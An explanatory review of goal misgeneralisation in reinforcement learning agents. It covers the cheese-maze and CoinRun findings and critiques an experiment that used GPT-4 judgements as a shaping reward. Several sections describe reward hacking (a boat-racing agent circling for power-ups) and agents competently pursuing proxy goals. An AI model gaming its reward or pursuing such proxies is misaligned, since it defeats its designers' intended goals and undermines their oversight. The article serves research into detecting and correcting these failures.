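# Using language model judgements as shaping rewards to correct proxy goals in reinforcement learning

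## How an agent rewarded correctly can still learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward for what it achieves. The reward represents the intended goal, which is what the designer wants the agent to pursue both during and after training. A large literature deals with rewards that designers get wrong, but a less obvious failure can occur when the reward is right. If another goal earns nearly the same reward in the situations the agent meets in training, the agent may learn that goal instead, and nobody may notice until it meets a situation where the two goals call for different behaviour. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. One proposed repair uses a language model to judge the agent's behaviour and turns its judgements into an additional reward.

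In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In every training maze the cheese lay in the upper right corner, and the mouse learned to get there. When the researchers then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

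Each maze is a *level*. At every step the level is in some state (the walls, the position of the mouse, the position of the cheese) and the agent picks an action, which for the mouse is a move. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each state is the *policy*, written $\pi$; the trained network implements it. One run from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, or rollout: the sequence of states and actions in that episode. The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

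$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. With the value Langosco and colleagues used, 0.999, a reward of 10 collected at step 20 counts for about 9.8. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise its expected return over the *training distribution*, which is the collection of levels that training draws on, with their frequencies. The mouse had a large one, 100,000 generated mazes over 200 million steps. The walls differed from maze to maze. The place of the cheese did not.

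The same thing happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. The maze agent's error was more persistent. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region of the corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that a mouse heading for the corner of a small region usually ends up close to the cheese, so it loses little reward.

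It is hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned when several goals fit its behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have learned to run to the end wall or to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, a second network that estimates future return during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the one that guided the agent's actions.

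The maze agent does not always choose the corner over the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, took one of these agents, trained with cheese somewhere in a 5×5 corner region, and ran it in about 5,000 mazes with a fork between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, and the agent tended to go for cheese that was near. "Go to the corner" therefore describes only a tendency. This is mildly encouraging for retraining such an agent, since training can build on some existing cheese-seeking.

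### Incompetence, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer knows what to do, or because it competently pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent, which must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot round the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the reward at every step. Standing still or moving at random would usually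 have earned more, a reward of 0 or 1.

Reward hacking is a different problem, because there the reward itself has a flaw and the agent exploits it. In a well-known case an agent playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under the reward actually paid and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the reward the designer should have paid. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies with

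$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a householder values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the householder would prefer the two clean rooms. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds cases in which the scoring rule is reasonable but bugs or gaps in the environment let the agent skip the challenge. It acknowledges that the boundary between these cases and those with a flawed scoring rule is fuzzy.

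In the reward-hacking literature, a "proxy reward" is the flawed reward that the designer actually gives the agent. A *proxy goal*, like the mouse's, is not itself rewarded, but pursuing it earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training and leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that hacks its reward scores highly on the reward function, whereas one that has misgeneralised scores poorly on the function that trained it once the situation changes. Correcting the reward function is the natural answer to reward hacking but does nothing for misgeneralisation. The two problems can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and then get an agent that generalises badly even from that specification.

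An agent's behaviour does not always show which failure has occurred. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, places an agent on a grid with pits and varies the reward for falling into one. At +20 the pit is the best destination, and the agent learned to seek it in all ten runs. At +5 the pit is a poor choice, but an under-trained agent still headed for it. The two agents' behaviour looks identical, and the exercise reports that the second case was at first mistaken for reward hacking.

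A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation must also distinguish it from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues set two conditions: the policy earns low reward in the new environment, and its trajectories are on average more probable if produced by an agent pursuing a reward than if produced by an unoptimised rule. On a small grid where they could compute both probabilities, they found a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the old goal position was goal-directed, and a 0.07 probability for one that had memorised a route. They acknowledge that the computation becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they also never formally define low reward. Shah and colleagues add the requirement that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, so a mouse that could not find its way to the cheese would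 count as incompetent.

### Levels that separate two goals

What went wrong in the maze has less to do with the reward than with the levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the point exact. Let $R$ be the reward for the intended goal, $\tilde R$ the reward that an agent would receive if the proxy goal were the real one, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-separating if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

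$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level separates the goals by a margin $C \geq 0$ if *some* policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than $C$:

$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "distinguishing".

Moving the cheese out of the corner usually produces a separating level, but not always. Suppose the mouse can pick up the cheese and walk on. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, every mouse that takes the quickest way to the corner also collects the cheese as fast as possible, so the level is not separating. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, a corner-seeking mouse may collect the cheese or miss it. This level counts as separating because some mice that pursue the corner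 perfectly will miss the cheese. The definition concerns only whether training in a level can penalise pursuit of the proxy; the reverse case doesn't matter here.

If training uses only non-separating levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns the highest return available under the intended goal in every one of them, so its average shortfall is zero. A mouse that wants the corner therefore receives the same score as a mouse that wants the cheese, and the reward cannot favour one over the other. Adding more mazes of the same kind or training for longer does not help. The reward function is correct, and it would favour the intended goal in a separating level, but training never includes one.

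When the reward doesn't settle which goal the agent learns, Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings reward more often along the way. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is still difficult. Langosco and colleagues trained one maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on coloured shapes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

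Further training does not necessarily remove a proxy goal. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one goal object and then on another. They also found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. The second-stage mazes in that analysis contained only the new object, so nothing in them discouraged the old preference.

An agent can still learn the wrong goal when its training rewards separate that goal from the right one. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, agents earn reward for apples and use shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. In training they had received reward for apples and never for shields, but overvaluing shields reduced their reward too little for training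 to correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where levels that separate the goals are rare.

Training with the correct reward on more levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy usually works. Longer episodes of 100 steps fixed the shield problem, and scattering the coins did much to fix CoinRun. But *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) considers designers who cannot do this because they have no access to the reward function in the new levels or cannot alter the training environment. Those designers need another source of information about the intended goal.

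### Shaping rewards and reward models

A *shaping reward* is a reward that designers add to the environment's own, or mix with it, to steer learning. If the maze gives a reward only when the mouse reaches the cheese, a designer might add a small bonus for every step that brings the mouse closer. The bonus can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour is best. If stepping away carries no penalty, the mouse can collect the bonus indefinitely by shuffling back and forth near the cheese. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but shaping in general has no such guarantee.

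A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict somebody's preferences and then pays the agent accordingly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and had them pick the better clip. The network assigns a reward $\hat r(s,a)$ to each state and action. To connect these rewards with the choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison:

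$$\hat P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

The left-hand side is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory, or piece of trajectory, to the second. If the rewards along the first sum to 2 and those along the second sum to 1, the formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward.

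Fitting the model means adjusting $\hat r$ until its predictions match the recorded choices. Each comparison contributes a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With the 73% prediction above, the loss is about 0.31 if the judge preferred the first trajectory and about 1.31 if the judge preferred the second, so a wrong prediction changes the rewards more. A tie counts as half a preference for each trajectory. Although the judge never rates individual steps, the fitted model gives a reward for each one, including steps in trajectories that no judge has seen. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to solve complex tasks.

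A reward model is still an estimate, and an agent may hack it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. A learned reward can therefore introduce reward hacking into a problem that started with a correct reward, though training may never find a policy that exploits it.

Nait El Barj and Sautory proposed replacing the human judge with a language model, and tried this on the cheese maze. The partly trained agent runs in levels chosen so that the two goals lead to different behaviour. The language model compares pairs of the agent's trajectories by how well they follow the intended goal, and a reward model learns to predict these judgements. Training then resumes on the original levels with the learned reward, $R_J$, either alone or mixed with the environment reward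 as $\lambda R_J + (1-\lambda)R$.

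## The maze experiment in which GPT-4 judged a mouse's paths

Nait El Barj and Sautory's January 2024 study still appears to be the only direct test of using a language model's judgements to correct a proxy goal. They used the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. In training, they placed the cheese in a corner region and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. At size 1, the cheese was always in the same place. In the test mazes, it could be anywhere.

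The experiment compared two mice, both trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic predicted and limits how far a single update can change the policy. Each mouse was to train for 75 million steps. The baseline mouse received the environment reward throughout. The other received it for the first two thirds of training, then a reward derived from the judgements of GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in late 2023.

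### Asking GPT-4 how the training might fail

After 50 million steps, the researchers paused training and collected 300 rollouts from the training mazes to show to GPT-4. They wrote each maze as a grid of numbers (1 for a wall, 0 for open path, 2 for the mouse's starting square, 10 for the cheese) and each path as a list of coordinates. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that the mouse gets its reward at the cheese and that training seemed to be going well, then asked for settings in which the mouse would miss the cheese despite its success in training.

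In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that nothing in training distinguished the cheese from its location. This is useful because a designer who doesn't know about a proxy can't build levels that separate it from the intended goal. But the percentage makes the result look stronger than it is. The one answer that Nait El Barj and Sautory print lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes, irregular shapes, new starting points and decoy cheeses, with a change in the cheese's location second. The researchers pursued only this problem, and they already knew from Langosco and colleagues that it was the right one. A designer without that knowledge would have had eight kinds of maze to build and test.

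The printed answer doesn't mention any particular path, so GPT-4 might have produced the same list from the description alone. The researchers also don't report trying the prompt on an agent without a proxy goal, which would have shown how often GPT-4 raises a false alarm.

### Comparing 1,800 pairs of paths

Following GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers generated mazes with the cheese in any position and ran the partly trained mouse once in each of 158 such mazes. It reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of these runs, and the researchers cut every path off at 50 steps to simplify the judging. Of the 12,403 possible pairs of runs, they kept the 1,800 whose two mazes had the same dimensions, so that maze size would not affect GPT-4's judgements.

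For each pair, the prompt gave both mazes and both paths, and stated that the mouse should get to the cheese and generalise this goal to other environments, and that the answers would train a reward model. GPT-4 had to begin its reply with the preferred path and then justify the choice. This was probably a poor format, since it kept GPT-4 from tracing the coordinates in writing before it answered.

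GPT-4 chose the second path it was shown in 56% of cases and the first in 43%, and judged the paths equal in the remaining 1%. The researchers therefore showed it every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two answers. If GPT-4 chose the same path both times, that path got the full preference. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

The bias implies that GPT-4's choice depended on the order of the paths in at least 13% of the pairs. A pair on which it chose the same path both times adds one vote to each position, so only the other pairs can produce the gap between 56% and 43%. Averaging keeps those pairs from training the reward model to prefer the worse path, but it labels their two paths as equally good, which may be false.

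A more serious weakness is that every comparison involved two different mazes. Suppose the cheese lies on the way to the corner in one maze and down a long side passage in the other. A mouse that only wants to reach the corner will collect the first cheese and miss the second. GPT-4 will presumably prefer the first path, although the mouse had the same goal in both, so the label will reflect where the cheese was. Comparing two paths through the same maze would have avoided this problem, but the researchers had only one rollout per maze.

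Many pairs also had no obvious answer, because both mice reached the cheese or both missed it. When 46% of the runs succeed, at most about half of the pairs can consist of one success and one failure. Yet GPT-4 gave a consistent preference in roughly 70% of pairs or more (the accuracy figures for the reward model, below, rule out a much larger share of ties), so in roughly a fifth of the pairs it consistently preferred one path over another with the same outcome. It may have favoured shorter routes or progress towards the cheese, which would be helpful, or an incidental feature of the maze. Nait El Barj and Sautory do not break the preferences down by outcome, so there is no way to know.

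In a separate test of whether GPT-4 could read the mazes, it was shown 100 mazes with trajectories, half of which reached the cheese, and asked whether the mouse had got there. It was right 77% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, and with 100 examples the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so GPT-4 could clearly do part of the task. But the task is easy. A few lines of code could find the 10 that marks the cheese in the grid and check, without error, whether the path reaches its coordinates. GPT-4 got nearly a quarter of the cases wrong, which makes its judgements a noisy source of reward.

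When the researchers asked GPT-4 to solve 50 mazes itself, it solved 10% of them, all of which needed three moves or fewer. They conclude that a model can supervise an agent at a task it cannot do, which they call promising for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check. The maze experiment gives this conclusion limited support, because checking that a finished route ends at the cheese takes a lookup rather than the search needed to find a route, and the simulator had already ensured that no path ran through a wall. In harder tasks, judging an outcome may be nearly as difficult as producing it.

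These numbers are for a 2023 model. Later models read grids and images better, but comparing whole trajectories can still be difficult. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents, performance fell most steeply for language models that compared trajectories in pairs, probably because a pair of full trajectories contains twice as much text.

### What the reward model learned from GPT-4

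The reward model was a small convolutional network that assigned a reward to each move. The researchers fitted it to GPT-4's preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, which took about an hour on one graphics card. They trained it on 1,412 pairs of rollouts, all from 142 of the mazes, and kept the other 388 pairs for validation. Each validation pair contained at least one rollout from the remaining 16 mazes.

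To score the model, they converted its predicted probabilities into the same set of labels used for GPT-4's answers. For each label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that matched GPT-4's. Recall is the share of pairs with that label from GPT-4 that the model also labelled that way.

| GPT-4's label | Predicted probability for the first path | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
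| First path clearly preferred | above 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Tie | above 0.375, up to 0.625 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Second path clearly preferred | up to 0.125 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

Two further labels, for weak preferences, covered the ranges in between. They applied when GPT-4 chose a path with the pair shown in one order but was indifferent when the order was reversed. Each label applied to only 0.8% of the pairs, and the model never predicted either one correctly.

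Nait El Barj and Sautory interpret these figures as a sign that the model is usefully cautious. They argue that it seldom gives a high reward but is nearly always right when it does, which filters out some of the noise in GPT-4's labels and makes high rewards informative.

Part of that caution comes from the cut-offs that Nait El Barj and Sautory chose, which count a prediction of 0.8 for the correct path as a miss. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.875 requires the summed rewards of the two paths to differ by $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, and a probability of 0.8 requires a difference of about 1.39. PPO trains on the rewards themselves, without cut-offs, so a difference of 1.39 would steer the mouse nearly as strongly as one of 1.95. The low recall is therefore weaker evidence about the training signal than it seems. The precision for ties is more worrying, because GPT-4 had expressed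 a preference in 61% of the pairs that the model scored as close to even, and some of those preferences may have mattered.

The validation set has 388 pairs but only 16 new rollouts. Sixteen rollouts can form at most 120 pairs, so at least 268 of the validation pairs compare a new rollout with one the model had already trained on. In this table, "correct" means that the model ranked a pair the same way GPT-4 did. The researchers do not report how often the model gave the higher reward to the mouse that had reached the cheese.

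### Returning to the original mazes

Training then resumed in the original mazes, with the cheese back in its corner region. The mouse now received a mixture of the learned reward $R_J$ and the environment reward $R$,

$$R' = \lambda R_J + (1-\lambda) R,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes. With $\lambda = 1$, which the researchers regard as the full method, the mouse gets nothing from the environment for reaching the cheese and depends on the reward model for the last 25 million steps. They also tried $\lambda = 0.5$.

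With $\lambda = 1$, the retrained mouse did better than the baseline in the test mazes for cheese regions of sizes 2 to 7 and 9. The gain was largest at size 4, where Nait El Barj and Sautory think the mouse's behaviour is still flexible enough to change. There was no gain at size 1, because the cheese was in the corner in every training maze. At large sizes the baseline generalised better, so there was less to correct. The mouse kept the maximum average reward of 10 in the training mazes at every region size, so the new reward had not made it worse at reaching the cheese there.

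The mixture was weaker, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a region smaller than 4, the mouse generalised no better than with the environment reward alone. The researchers explain that the reward model penalised corner-seeking only rarely and mildly, so the environment reward outweighed it. The scales of the two rewards make this plausible. A difference of about 2 between the summed rewards of two paths is enough for the reward model to count as certain, while the cheese gives a reward of 10. At $\lambda = 0.5$ these become 1 and 5. The researchers do not mention rescaling either reward before mixing them, so $\lambda = 0.5$ may not have given them equal influence.

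The mixture's shortfall faded in larger regions. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute this to the reward model becoming the main influence on the mouse, but they don't explain why that would happen when the cheese still gives a reward of 10. It seems at least as likely that the environment reward alone had begun to train the mouse toward the right goal, because a mouse that goes to the corner of a large region often misses the cheese.

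### Other explanations for the improvement

The researchers believe the method worked because the reward model had learned to penalise a mouse that keeps going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. They add that it encouraged exploration and better recognition of cues in the maze. They did not test this explanation, for example by comparing the rewards the model gives for moves towards the corner and towards the cheese.

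Chance is one alternative explanation for the gains. Nait El Barj and Sautory describe one baseline agent and one retrained agent, and they don't mention error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. Each score is an average over the last 1.5 million training steps, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but not differences between runs. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, checked that their agents behaved consistently across several seeds. The retrained mouse gained at sizes 7 and 9 but not at 8, which suggests that differences between runs were about as large as the effect, at least in that range. Still, pure noise would rarely produce seven gains and no losses. If each of the seven differences were equally likely to go either way, all of them would favour the retrained mouse 1 time in 128.

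That calculation can't rule out a cause shared by all the retrained mice. They differed from the baseline in having GPT-4's preferences, but also in having a new reward at all for the last third of training. Even a vague or noisy reward might make a mouse wander more, and so come across the cheese more often when it is in an unexpected place. The training score might not show this, because the mouse gets 10 for reaching the cheese however long it takes. The researchers don't report the obvious control, which is to shuffle GPT-4's preferences at random among the pairs, fit a reward model to the shuffled labels and retrain the mouse on that model.

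The results give some evidence that the reward model's output was not entirely meaningless. At $\lambda = 1$ the mouse went 25 million steps without any reward from the environment and still reached the cheese in every training maze. With a meaningless reward it would probably have lost some of that skill. But a reward model that had learned only "keep making progress through the maze" might also have preserved the skill, so this does not show that GPT-4's judgements about the *goal* were responsible. A useful second control would fit a reward model to the same 158 rollouts, labelled by a program that checks whether the mouse reached the cheese. This would show how much the method loses through GPT-4's errors.

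It is also unclear how long the baseline trained. The main text gives 75 million steps, but the appendix lists 50 million for the base agent and plots its scores over 50 million. The appendix may describe only the phase that both agents shared. If the baseline in the final comparison stopped at 50 million, the retrained mouse had 50% more training, which could itself have affected the result. In another game where a mouse looks for cheese, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training beyond 200 million steps slightly reduced goal misgeneralisation. They also found that when the true and proxy goals differed in one training level in a thousand, misgeneralisation gradually disappeared under ordinary training.

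### How new the test mazes were

Nait El Barj and Sautory say that the agent never sees the test environment during training, and they present their method as a way to counter misgeneralisation without explicitly training on such data. This is true of the policy, since PPO never updated it on a maze with the cheese outside the usual region. But the reward model learned from 158 mazes with the cheese placed at random, and the researchers generated their test mazes by the same rule, so the mouse's reward carried information about the test distribution. The experiment shows that a reward fitted to one sample of these mazes can help in others like them. It doesn't test whether the reward would help in a kind of maze that GPT-4 had not anticipated.

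The arrangement makes sense when designers cannot compute the reward in new levels, but the maze is an odd example because its reward is easy to compute wherever the cheese is. A comparison with direct training on the same 158 mazes would have been informative, even if only as an upper limit. Direct training might have been hard to beat, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had already helped a great deal in CoinRun.

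### Gaps in the account

Nait El Barj and Sautory give the region sizes as 1 to 10 in one passage and 0 to 10 in another. They report an improvement for seven sizes and none for three, which adds up to ten and fits the first range. If they also tested size 0, its result is missing.

The paper also describes running "our agent" in the 158 mazes, but the researchers had trained a separate agent for each region size. They do not specify which one they used or whether each size had its own reward model, and they give only one set of accuracy figures. If all sizes shared a single reward model, it had learned from the habits of one mouse and may have worked best on mice with similar habits. The peak at size 4 could then partly reflect the choice of that mouse.

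The researchers say they copied the hyperparameters (training settings) of Langosco and colleagues to allow a direct comparison, but the two published lists differ. Langosco and colleagues trained on the game's hard setting for 200 million steps, with 64 copies of the environment per worker process. The later study lists the easy setting, 50 million steps and 32 copies. A region of a given size may therefore not be equivalent in the two studies.

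They go too far in concluding that the agent always learns a location, and never a feature such as the cheese, whatever the training method. The agent that Mini and colleagues examined, which had no judge, had learned something about the cheese as well as the corner. It mostly went to the cheese when it had to choose between them. Mini and colleagues also found that eleven of the 128 channels at one layer of its network tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single value in one channel often sent the mouse to a square they had chosen.

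### Replications and related experiments

No replication or direct follow-up of the study seems to have appeared by October 2026, though a small one could have gone unnoticed, and no code seems to have been released. Citations are also hard to find. *EAPO* (2025), which is about training with on-demand expert help, lists the study among its references but works on a different problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not discuss the study, though they do discuss two other recent proposals against goal misgeneralisation, one that describes the task to the agent in words and one that lets it ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

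The closest related work is a personal project with a similar sequence of steps, Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values*. Whittingham trained a robot on a household grid to reach a piece of fruit quickly. A cat stood roughly between the robot and the fruit, and the robot killed the cat if it drove over the cat's square. Whittingham sent the images from 10,000 episodes to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to describe what had happened, discuss whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, and then answer yes or no. The prompt never mentioned the cat. GPT-4o-mini judged the robot's actions misaligned in 6,052 of the 6,240 episodes in which the cat died and in 12 of the 3,760 in which it lived.

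A reward model then predicted these verdicts with 97.6% accuracy on 2,000 episodes that Whittingham had held back. The robot was trained further with PPO, receiving no reward for episodes where the reward model predicted disapproval. This raised the cat's survival rate from 37.6% to 93.6%, and a second round raised it to 96.9%. The share of episodes in which the robot found the fruit fell from 99.0% at the start to 94.1% at the end. The judgements were sensitive to the prompt's wording. With an earlier prompt that used the word "violate" to ask whether the actions went against human values, GPT-4o-mini disapproved of nearly everything, and the feedback was useless for training.

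The effect on the robot is larger than any shown for the mouse, and it rests on about 60 times as many judged episodes. But the robot didn't have a proxy goal in the relevant sense. Its original reward was wrong because it left out the cat, and the judge supplied the missing part. The robot also continued training in the same kind of episode that GPT-4o-mini had judged, with the cat in the way, so it could incur the penalty directly. The mouse had to learn from a reward about misplaced cheese while training in mazes where the cheese was never far from the corner.

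## Deciding whether a judge's reward can help

In the maze experiment, the mouse resumed training in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the corner. The learned reward could therefore correct the mouse's goal only in mazes where the cheese was near the corner but not in it. Nait El Barj and Sautory describe this as a trade-off between how confounded the environment is and how informative the reward model is.

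If the cheese is always exactly in the corner, the environment is fully confounded. Both goals then lead to the same paths, so a reward computed from those paths can't favour either goal, however well the judge understood the intended one. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average but uninformative in the mazes where the agent trains, because it gives the same reward to everything the agent does there. If the cheese is often far from the corner, the environment reward already penalises corner-seeking, so the judge has little to correct. A judge can help only between these extremes, which fits the finding that the mouse gained most at an intermediate region size. Nait El Barj and Sautory don't estimate how wide this useful range is, but a theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues can be used to estimate it roughly.

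### When a proxy goal is nearly optimal

Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that separate the two goals by a margin $C$. Suppose that the other levels don't separate them at all, and that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends with a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They prove that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a share $\beta$ of the deployment levels separate the goals, that policy falls short of the best possible return there by more than $\beta C$.

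The proof is short. Take a policy $\tilde\pi$ that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in the non-separating levels, by definition, and it can lose at most 1 in each of the others. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\Lambda$ the training distribution, then

$$V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda) - V^R(\tilde\pi;\Lambda) \leq \alpha \cdot 1 \leq \varepsilon.$$

If the tolerance for average loss is 0.05 and the cheese is outside the corner in 3 of every 100 training mazes, a mouse that always seeks the corner loses at most 0.03 on average, so training may stop without correcting it. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of deployment mazes, and the mouse loses more than 0.5 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

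The theorem shows that training *could* end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theory. One of their experiments, in a game called Cheese on a Dish, suggests how much these biases matter. The mouse must reach the cheese, which sits on a dish in most training mazes. The agent sees each maze as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for the mouse, one for the cheese and normally six identical ones for the dish. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when the cheese and the dish were rarely apart. Extra copies made training much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish, although they added no information and left $\alpha$ unchanged.

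Raising $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ doesn't fully remove the danger, because a mouse that ignores the cheese in only some of the separating mazes loses less than one that always ignores it. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a mouse can ignore the cheese in half of those mazes and still be within the tolerance.

### How a judge's reward changes the threshold

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, extends the theorem to a judge. Suppose that in every separating level, pursuing the proxy costs 1 under the environment reward $R$ and $p$ under the judge-derived reward $R_J$, and that it costs nothing in other levels. Under the mixture $\lambda R_J + (1-\lambda)R$, the average cost of pursuing the proxy is

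$$\alpha\,[(1-\lambda) + \lambda p].$$

Training can rule out a policy that always pursues the proxy only if this cost exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the separating levels must make up the following share of training:

| Reward used | Cost of the proxy under $R_J$ | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment only ($\lambda = 0$) | any | above 5% |
| Judge only ($\lambda = 1$) | $p = 3$ | above 1.7% |
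| Equal mixture ($\lambda = 0.5$) | $p = 3$ | above 2.5% |
| Judge only ($\lambda = 1$) | $p = 0.5$ | above 10% |

A judge's reward that penalises the proxy three times as heavily as the environment does would therefore help if between 1.7% and 5% of the training levels separate the goals. Above 5% the environment reward is enough, and below 1.7% even the heavier penalty is too weak. If $\alpha = 0$, the penalty is zero for any $\lambda$ and $p$, so a perfect judge helps no more than a random one.

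The last row of the table, where the judge does harm, is quite realistic. GPT-4 was right only 77% of the time about whether a mouse had reached the cheese. Suppose a judge this accurate gave a mouse a reward of 1 whenever it classified the mouse as successful. A success would receive only 0.54 more reward on average than a failure ($2 \times 0.77 - 1$), and the required share of separating levels would rise to about 9.3%. This figure is only a guide, because a reward model fitted to many comparisons may average out some of the errors. But a designer who already has a correct reward can easily make things worse by replacing it with a noisy copy.

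The calculation assumes that both rewards are on a common scale and that the tolerance $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. Multiplying every reward by three gives $p = 3$, but it also triples the reward lost to every detour, so the tolerance would presumably triple too and nothing would change. Many implementations of PPO, including the one in the maze experiment, also cancel such scaling by normalising rewards. Whether the judge-derived reward can help therefore depends on how heavily it penalises the proxy compared with the agent's ordinary mistakes. The tolerance may also fall if the reward speeds up learning by giving useful feedback at every step, or rise if the reward is noisy.

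A larger cheese region in the maze experiment makes the two goals diverge more often and also makes the mouse lose more by going to the corner when they do, so the region's size is not a measure of $\alpha$. In a region four squares on a side, the cheese would miss the exact corner in 15 mazes out of 16 if every square were open. That makes $\alpha$ about 94%, far above any threshold in the table, yet mice trained on small regions still learned to go to the corner because they lost little by doing so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated how often the goals diverge from how much the mouse loses in a similar game, by keeping mazes with misplaced cheese rare and changing how far from the corner the cheese could be in them. Ordinary training generalised poorly at every distance they tried.

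### Finding the confound

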